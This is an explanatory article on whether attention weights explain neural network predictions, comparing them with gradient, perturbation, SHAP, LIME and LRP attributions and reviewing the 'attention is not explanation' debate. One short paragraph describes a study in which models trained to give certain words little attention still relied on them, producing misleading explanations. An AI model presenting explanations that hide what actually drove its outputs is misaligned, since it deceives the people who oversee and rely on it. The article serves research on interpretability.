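# Attention weights and post-hoc methods as explanations of neural network predictions

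## Attention weights, post-hoc methods and what counts as an explanation

Neural networks classify documents, translate text and answer questions, using millions or billions of learned numbers to compute an output from an input. Nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers, so people who build or use these networks often ask only which parts of the input mattered for a single prediction, and by how much. The usual answer is an attribution, a score for each part of the input that is supposed to measure its importance for a given output. In text, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and software tends to show the scores as colours over the sentence.

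Such scores can come from attention, a mechanism in many networks that computes a weight for each token as part of the ordinary calculation. Ranking the tokens by weight gives an attention-based explanation. An analyst can also get a post-hoc explanation by running a separate procedure on the finished network, such as deleting a word to see how the output changes.

Attention-based and post-hoc methods can disagree on a single short text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) applied seven scoring methods to one review that a network had classified by sentiment. All seven gave the word "questionable" a high score, but the two attention-based methods ranked "popular" first, and none of the five post-hoc methods did. Only two methods, both post-hoc, marked "questionable" as pushing the classification towards negative.

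### How a network computes attention weights

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in 2015 for machine translation. They already plotted the weights, which often linked a word to its translation, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) recall in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Researchers have therefore used attention weights to understand models since the mechanism was introduced. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) then introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in which attention alone carries information from one token to another. They mentioned in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

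The calculation has four steps. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. It then multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices to get three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query $q$ belongs to the token whose representation the network is updating, while the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ belong to the tokens it can draw on. Next, the network compares the query with every key by a dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up), divides by the square root of the key length $d$, and passes the results through a function called the softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

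$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of token $t$. Last, the network forms a weighted average of the value vectors:

$$\tilde{v} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

If an input has three tokens whose scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always sum to 1, so a token's weight can fall merely because another token's score has risen. The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero unless the designers mask that token out, as they do in text generators to block words that come later in the sequence.

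An older variant, additive attention, compares the query and key with a small neural network instead of a dot product. The softmax and the average stay the same. Much of the early argument about attention as explanation concerned this variant. Bastings and Filippova note that the typical model in that argument was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention step on top. Unlike a transformer, such a model has exactly one weight per word, which makes it tempting to read the weights as an explanation.

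### One prediction, thousands of weights

A transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the network joins the outputs of eight heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both the attention step and the feed-forward step have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so information can also reach later layers without passing through attention. These steps make up one layer, and the half of the model that reads the input has six such layers.

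Each token has its own query, so one head in one layer produces a table of weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 400 weights per head, or 19,200 across the six layers of eight heads each. To get one score per token, someone has to choose how to combine these weights.

The first choice is the row. Text classifiers often add a special token whose final representation feeds the verdict, and Lopardo and colleagues accordingly keep only the row that belongs to it. The second choice is how to merge the $K$ heads. The two most common options are the mean and the maximum:

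$$\text{mean}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)} \qquad\qquad \text{max}_t = \max_i \alpha_t^{(i)}$$

Taking the mean of attention weights across heads can rank tokens differently from taking the maximum. Suppose three heads give token A weights of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05, and give token B weights of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50. B ranks higher by the mean (0.37 against 0.30), but A ranks higher by the maximum (0.80 against 0.50). Neither ranking is a mistake, because the mean favours tokens with moderate weights from many heads, while the maximum favours tokens with a large weight from one head.

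An analyst must also choose whether to use the first layer's weights, the last layer's, an average or a product. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a product scheme called attention rollout, which treats each layer's weights as transition probabilities and multiplies them across layers. Given these options, a deep model has no single attention explanation, and "the model attended to this word" is incomplete without specifying the row, the heads and the layers.

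### Why a weight is not yet an importance

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separate models that people can read as they stand, which they call inherently interpretable, from models that need a post-hoc method. Their simplest example of a readable model is the linear one:

$$y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

The size of a coefficient $k_i$ gives the strength of feature $i$'s influence, and its sign gives the direction. (Even here they add a warning: when features are correlated, the coefficients no longer tell the reader enough about what each one contributes.)

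Attention looks like the same kind of thing. The network computes the weights in the forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output, and uses them directly, so they are not an approximation of what it does. People therefore call attention an intrinsic explanation, and in a limited sense they are right. Nobody disputes that $\alpha_t$ is the share of $v_t$ in the average. But it is a further claim that token $t$ was important for the prediction, and the comparison with the linear model shows where that claim could go wrong.

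The linear model adds the product of coefficient and feature directly to its output, whereas a network adds the product of weight and value vector to an intermediate vector that later steps transform. Those steps may amplify, reverse or cancel a token's contribution (Lopardo and colleagues work this out exactly for a network with one layer). A weight's position is also less informative than it seems because, as Bastings and Filippova point out, the weight describes one point in the computation, where the representation at each position may already contain information from other positions. A large weight on the position of "questionable" in an upper layer applies to all the information accumulated there, which need not come mostly from that word.

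The formula for $\alpha_t$, which contains queries and keys, also leaves out the output, so a classifier with ten topics has the same weights for all ten topic scores. And since the weights are never negative, they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

That attention weights measure importance is therefore a hypothesis, though none of this proves that attention is uninformative. The practical consequence, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is that claims of inherent interpretability need verification, and explanations from "inherently interpretable" models should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

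### The post-hoc methods and the question behind each

Post-hoc methods give each token a score for a single prediction, but they are designed to answer different questions. Here, $f(x)$ is the network's score for a chosen output, such as "positive review", and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

The plainest gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

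The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the embedding moved by a very small amount. An embedding has many entries, so the derivative is a vector, which the analyst has to reduce to one number. Lopardo and colleagues list three ways to do this: averaging the entries, summing their absolute values, or taking the vector's length. The last two are never negative, so they don't distinguish support for the prediction from opposition to it.

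Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the embedding that is actually there:

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

Gradient-times-input estimates how much a token adds to the score compared with an all-zero embedding, assuming the score changes linearly between the two. Bastings and Filippova say that the plain gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient-times-input measures saliency. A network can be highly sensitive to changes at a position even though the current word there contributed little to the score.

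Both methods fail where the network's output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input receives zero attribution even though it alone determines the output.

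Their remedy, integrated gradients, replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or all-zero embeddings:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(p(s)\big)\,ds$$

Here $p(s)$ is the point that lies a fraction $s$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

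Integrated gradients therefore divides the difference between the model's output at this input and its output at the baseline among the features, so changing the baseline changes what is being explained. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines give different attributions that are both correct. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. From the baseline (1, 0), the second feature gets everything, because only it has changed.

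Perturbation methods do without derivatives and change the input outright. Leave-one-out asks what the score would have been without a given token:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

Researchers remove the token by setting its embedding to zero or by dropping the word from the text. For $n$ tokens, the method takes $n + 1$ forward passes. It does not detect the influence of redundant words. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either alone is enough for a negative verdict, then deleting one changes nothing and both words score zero.

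LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it around the question of which simple model best imitates the complex one near this input. The procedure makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the network on each, and fits a linear surrogate model $g$ to the results. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. Formally, LIME minimises

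$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close a copy $z$ is to the original and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words that $g$ can use. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. They carry signs: in the authors' illustration, a model predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" count for the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

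SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine that the tokens arrive one at a time. Each arrival changes the expected score, and the size of the change depends on who is already present. SHAP asks how much a token changes the score on average over all orders of arrival:

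$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of other tokens, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the tokens in $S$ are known. The factorials give the fraction of orderings in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. In the review with two redundant words, each word comes before the other in half of the orderings and then produces the whole effect, so each receives half the credit, whereas leave-one-out gave them none.

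Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only this formula satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, features missing from the input score zero, and a feature's score does not drop when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The proof does not settle what $v(S)$ should be, or what it means for a word to be unknown. Exact computation is impractical for most texts, since even 20 tokens have about a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with the same kind of regression as LIME, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived for this purpose.

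Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The basic rule gives each unit $i$ a part of the relevance $R_j$ of every unit $j$ above it, in proportion to what $i$ sent to $j$ in the forward pass:

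$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the strength of its connection to $j$. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text. The relevances in each layer add up to the score for the chosen class, and each input gets one number for or against that class. Different kinds of layer need different rules, so the result depends partly on the network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because two networks that compute the same function can receive different explanations. Sarpong and Commey are less critical, and say that LRP gives such networks the same explanation under standard rules on particular architectures, though this may not hold for an unfamiliar architecture. Attention weights can also differ between networks that compute the same function, because they are part of the internal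 structure.

Two sound methods can therefore disagree even about a model simple enough to understand fully. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because the output stays at zero if only one of them changes from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

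### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to people. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have no connection with either subject. This explanation is implausible as a way to recognise an atheist's post, but it is very likely faithful to the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "church" would have looked more reasonable to readers but would have hidden the classifier's reliance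 on irrelevant words.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because people who rate an explanation compare it with their own reasons, which may differ from the model's. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

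It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is, because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly and compare them with it. Researchers rely on proxies, most often deleting the top-scored tokens and measuring how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition. The analyst first fixes a family of interventions and a tolerance, and a faithful attribution must predict the measured effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. This condition is called agreement, and a second condition, validity, concerns the inputs on which the scores rest. Gradient methods fall short on agreement because a model's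 response to a tiny change is a poor guide to its response to the larger changes people have in mind, while the problem with perturbation methods is validity, since their baselines are unlike the model's training data. Under this definition, a claim that scores are faithful must specify the interventions, because the same scores might predict the effect of deleting words but not of rephrasing them.

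### What to compare

Faithfulness is the first criterion for choosing between attention and post-hoc methods, and for many purposes it outweighs the rest. Four other criteria follow almost directly from how each score is computed: whether it has a sign, whether it refers to a chosen output, what access to the model it requires and how much computation it needs.

| Score | Separates support from opposition | Refers to a chosen output | Access needed | Computation for $n$ tokens |
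|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | No | No | Model internals | One forward pass |
| Gradient | Only if the analyst keeps the sign | Yes | Model internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | Model internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Model internals | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Yes | Inputs and outputs | $n + 1$ forward passes |
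| LIME | Yes | Yes | Inputs and outputs | Often thousands of forward passes |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | Inputs and outputs | About $2^n$ evaluations if exact, fewer with sampling |
| LRP | Yes | Yes | Model internals and custom rules | One forward and one modified backward pass |

Saving computation is a weak argument for using attention weights as explanations, because gradients need little more. Attention weights require no extra computation once the model has run, while a gradient adds only one backward pass, which Bastings and Filippova note takes a single line of code in a common framework. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs require much more computation. With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a large random forest (a model made of many decision trees), and around ten minutes for one prediction of an image network.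 However, such methods may be the only ones available to a user who can reach a commercial model only through a query interface.

The sixth criterion is stability, which means that if two inputs are nearly the same and the model treats them alike, their explanations should be nearly the same too. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, may also give different explanations when run twice on the same input. A stable method can still be a poor one, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable.

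The last criterion is usefulness, which depends on the reader. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on attention often don't say who the user is, though they typically imply a developer who wants to find faults in a model. A developer needs a faithful explanation and can tolerate a messy one. A doctor deciding whether to act on one prediction needs an explanation short enough to check against medical knowledge, so a list of hundreds of weighted features would not help, even if it were accurate.

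Researchers hold four main positions on attention as explanation. Critics argue that attention weights do not explain predictions, because they often disagree with other measures of importance and because very different weights can produce the same output. Defenders reply that attention can still provide one explanation among several, if the claim is narrow and is tested on the task in question. Others accept that raw weights are misleading and try to correct them by including the value vectors or tracing the weights through the layers. A fourth group argues that post-hoc methods are a doubtful standard for judging attention, because their scores depend on baselines and artificial inputs and can contradict one another.

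## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

By 2019, researchers in language processing often printed attention weights as a heat map over the input and treated the darkest words as the cause of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They accepted that attention makes networks more accurate but denied that the weights show why a model made a particular prediction, and they warned against building "just-so stories" on heat maps.

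In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should have two properties if they explain predictions faithfully. First, the weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients. Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the alternative weights are equally plausible as an explanation of it.

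Jain and Wallace looked for these properties mainly in BiLSTMs with one attention step, which averages the network's hidden states (one vector for each position in the text) before a final layer makes the prediction. They trained these networks on twelve tasks. Seven were to sort film reviews, tweets, news items or hospital discharge notes into two classes, four were to answer questions, and one was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

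### Agreement with gradients and deletion

To compare attention with another measure, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It takes every pair of tokens in a text and checks whether the two measures put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. Rankings with a τ of 0.4 order 70% of pairs the same way, and those with a τ of 0.1 order 55% the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

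Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient, so it measured how the output responds to a word when the word's share of attention stays as shown in the heat map. This excludes any influence the word has by changing the weights. Leave-one-out includes that influence, and its results were similar. The table gives the average correlations, with a range where a dataset has several classes or tasks.

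| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No recurrence: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
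| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions on news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three sets of simple questions) | 8 to 421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

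In the BiLSTMs, attention agrees only modestly with either measure. On 20 Newsgroups there is almost no agreement, although the classifier separates baseball posts from hockey posts well.

The last column comes from a simpler network without recurrence, which passes each word's embedding through one small layer on its own. There the correlations run from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the gap comes from mixing: attention in a BiLSTM assigns weights to hidden states that may carry information from every other word, but a heat map paints the weights onto the original words. The gradient for the word "waste" picks up that word's influence through all the hidden states it has reached, whereas the attention weight at "waste" covers one state only. In the simpler network each state belongs to one word, so the two measures have less room to differ. (The highest values in that column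 need some caution, because the networks without recurrence did markedly worse at answering questions.)

Low correlations could also be an artefact of the statistic. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and the order in which two methods rank them is mostly noise, which pulls τ towards zero. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should affect every comparison, but gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. The simpler network also processed the same irrelevant words, so the noise should have lowered its correlations too. They concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few top words, which are the ones readers of a heat map notice. They also grant that gradients and leave-one-out are no ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective. The low correlations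 are therefore a warning sign, but how much they count against attention depends on whether agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness at all.

### Different weights, same output

The second property is that changing the attention weights should change the prediction. To test this, Jain and Wallace ran each text through a trained BiLSTM, kept the hidden states fixed, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output probabilities. For many texts the output barely changed, even when most of the original attention weight was on a single word.

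Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer an explanation in terms of geometry. Write each hidden state as the mean state plus a difference, $h_t = \bar{h} + d_t$. Because the weights sum to one, the attention average is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

The weights affect only the second term. If the hidden states all lie close together, that term is small and any set of weights gives nearly the same average. Mohankumar and colleagues measured closeness by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean:

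$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets tested. On the diabetes notes it was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors pointing in random directions. Shuffling the weights did change the predictions of LSTMs trained to keep their hidden states apart, which supports this account.

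Random shuffling might miss the most telling alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. They looked for weights $\alpha'$ as far as possible from the original $\alpha$ that left the output $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of attention weights and cannot exceed 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output, and for two classes it equals the change in the probability of either one. The search allowed a TVD of at most $\epsilon$, which was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, and it often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum.

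Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The BiLSTM scored it 0.01, a confident negative, and the attention heat map highlighted "waste". Their search for alternative weights found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random moved the score by a median of 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so presenting either heat map as the reason is misleading.

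The diabetes notes were an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found no distant alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes indicate diabetes almost unmistakably, so moving attention away from them changes the prediction sharply.

### What a second set of weights proves

The experiment's finding that other weights give the same output is not enough to show that the original weights explain nothing, because such alternatives often exist for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose three tokens contribute the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the network used the first set, those weights still produced the average, even though the second set would have given the same result.

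Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general result. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the length of a head's value vectors. An alternative set of weights must reproduce $d_v$ numbers in the head's output and must also sum to one, which makes $d_v + 1$ conditions on $n$ weights. If the text is long enough, at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions remain in which the weights can move without any effect on the output. Since softmax weights are never zero, a small enough step in such a direction leaves them all positive, and infinitely many valid alternatives exist. BERT, a transformer from Google that researchers have studied heavily, has value vectors of length 64. For a text of 512 tokens, each of its heads has at least 447 such directions.

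Brunner and colleagues regard this as a challenge to reading attention weights directly. It also weakens the inference from the film review. The theorem applies to a head whether or not its weights track importance, so the existence of a second set of weights cannot show that the first was uninformative. However, the theorem guarantees only alternatives close to the original weights. Jain and Wallace found empirically that very distant alternatives were common in their networks, and this finding needs a separate explanation.

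One possible explanation is redundancy. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) describes a review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a favourable verdict if it received high attention. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Each passage is then a genuine reason for the verdict, and finding a second does not discredit the first. Jain and Wallace anticipated this point and replied that a model should then highlight all its plausible reasons, though they accepted that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

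Redundancy explains the passages of praise better than it explains the word "was", which is more likely a case of mixing. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" may already contain the negative judgement that "waste" helped to create. Attention to either position would then give the final layer much the same information. On this reading, the experiment is evidence against treating a weight on a position as a weight on the word printed there, but it leaves open whether attention selected useful information.

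In another of their examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), the search moved attention from Sandra's destination to John's, and the answer stayed almost the same. A simpler explanation is that both destinations are "garden", so the network could read the correct answer from either position.

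The experiment does refute a stronger claim that readers may infer from a heat map, that the network gave its verdict because it attended to a particular word and would have given a different one had it attended elsewhere. Naim and Asher hold that a faithful explanation must support this kind of counterfactual, and weights that can change greatly without changing the prediction do not support it. The experiment does not refute the weaker claim that the weights carry some information about what mattered to the prediction. Jain and Wallace note that the attention module might be very unlikely to produce the weights their search found, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) based much of their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on this limitation.

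*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models, including BERT, that were penalised during training for attending to certain words. The trained models gave those words little weight but still used them to make predictions. This shows that a network can itself produce low attention weights for words it relies on heavily, though it does not show that ordinary training leads to the same result.

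### Deleting the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which checked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states, not the original words, by importance to the final decision. The test takes the states as they arrive at the attention step, so the earlier mixing of information between words cannot by itself cause a failure.

Serrano and Smith's networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some attended to all the words of a document at once, while others first combined words into sentences and then attended to the sentences. Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder, the part of the network that lets neighbouring words influence each other before attention. Some networks had a recurrent encoder that covered the whole text, some had a convolutional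 encoder that covered two neighbours on each side of a word, and some had no encoder.

To delete an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4 when the largest is deleted. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, and the final layer would receive vectors unlike any in its training. They then reran the final layer and checked whether the predicted class had changed.

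In the vast majority of texts, deleting the most attended item did not change the decision, even in networks that typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Attention does look somewhat informative, since deleting that item usually had more effect than deleting a random one, and where the random item mattered more, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. However, one item's weight often exceeded another's by 0.4 even though deleting either had almost the same effect.

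Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items from the top of a ranking, one at a time, until the decision flipped, which should take few deletions if the ranking is good. Finding the smallest set that flips a decision would mean trying every subset, which is infeasible, so they compared rankings by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random. The attention ranking did better than the random one but, in most comparisons, worse than the gradient ranking. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the texts for which the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions outnumbered those for which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

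The definition of their gradient suggests why. They differentiated the probability $p$ of the predicted class with respect to each attention weight. If $r = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ is the attention average, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \alpha_t} = h_t \cdot \nabla_r\, p$$

This quantity depends on the content of the hidden state $h_t$ and on the class the network predicted. The weight $\alpha_t$ determines only how much of $h_t$ enters the average. A sentence that is evidence against the predicted class can have a large weight, and deleting it makes the network more confident. Deleting sentences in order of attention removes such a sentence early and wastes a step, while the gradient ranking puts it near the bottom.

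The comparison favours the gradient by design, because the analyst computes it from the same decision that the test tries to flip. That advantage is fair if the goal is to explain why the model made that decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge a looser notion of importance that their test does not measure, in which the largest weights would mark the items that push most strongly towards any class. However, in 14 of the 24 models, the gradient's top item flipped the decision on its own less often than the top attention item did, so the gradient's lead must come from texts that need several deletions.

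Under every ranking, it took many deletions to change the predictions. In several comparisons on networks that attended to individual words, at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until almost nothing remained, even though the documents ran to hundreds of tokens and the task had at least five classes. This result counts against short explanations in general, because the tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input affect the prediction more than others. If a prediction depends on evidence spread over the whole text, no ranking will produce a short explanation.

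Decisions flipped sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better, though the product of the two often ranked them better than either alone. Jain and Wallace had also found their strongest correlations in networks without an encoder. The two studies used different tests, but both suggest that mixing information across items before the attention step is a main reason attention is an unreliable guide to importance. Serrano and Smith reached a milder conclusion than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

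### How far the experiments reach

These experiments used small recurrent networks, most of them with one or two attention steps. Neither study tested a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, which has many attention heads in many layers.

The results also depend on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the shuffling on a wider set of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 percentage points for classifiers that read a single text, but by about 28 to 69 points for tasks with two texts. On SNLI, one model fell from 75.7% to about 35%, roughly the accuracy of guessing among three answers. In translation, shuffling removed nearly all of the model's performance.

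The difference comes from the source of the query. A classifier with a single text has no second text to supply a query, so it scores each hidden state using that state alone. Vashishth and colleagues compare this to a gate, a common component that scales signals up or down, and a network can do nearly as well without it. When they fixed all the weights to be equal during training and use, the classifiers lost only about half a point. In the basic model for two texts, the question or hypothesis affects the final layer only through the attention weights, so shuffling the weights prevents that information from reaching it.

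Jain and Wallace had also tested three of the datasets with large losses (SNLI, CNN and bAbI), but they treated strong effects of shuffling as the exception. Their finding about shuffling therefore needs qualification beyond single-text classification. The result of the adversarial search holds up better, because a network can depend heavily on its attention weights and still have one unusual alternative set of weights that gives the same answer.

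Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT, and accuracy fell even when the input was a single text. This is unsurprising, because only attention carries information between tokens in BERT. The result shows that the weights matter to the computation, but a word with a large weight may still be unimportant.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran a similar test on four small transformers that generate text. They added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. The strongest bonus raised the attention on these tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or in the smaller of two LLaMA models. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out, and the larger LLaMA model showed signs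 of harm in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, and that the amount of attention they receive matters little.

That conclusion agrees with the critics, but the evidence is thin. Dangal and Shakya checked whether the bonus had moved attention only at a distance of five positions, so they may have found no effect at 40 to 90 positions because the bonus did not work there. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya also argue that how much attention a model loses with distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts. But in their main comparison, the model that lost more attention also retrieved worse (58.5% against 84% at 80 tokens), as one would expect if attention mattered. An average over whole classes of words is also weak evidence of whether the weights correctly rank the words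 behind one prediction.

### Choosing a method built for the question

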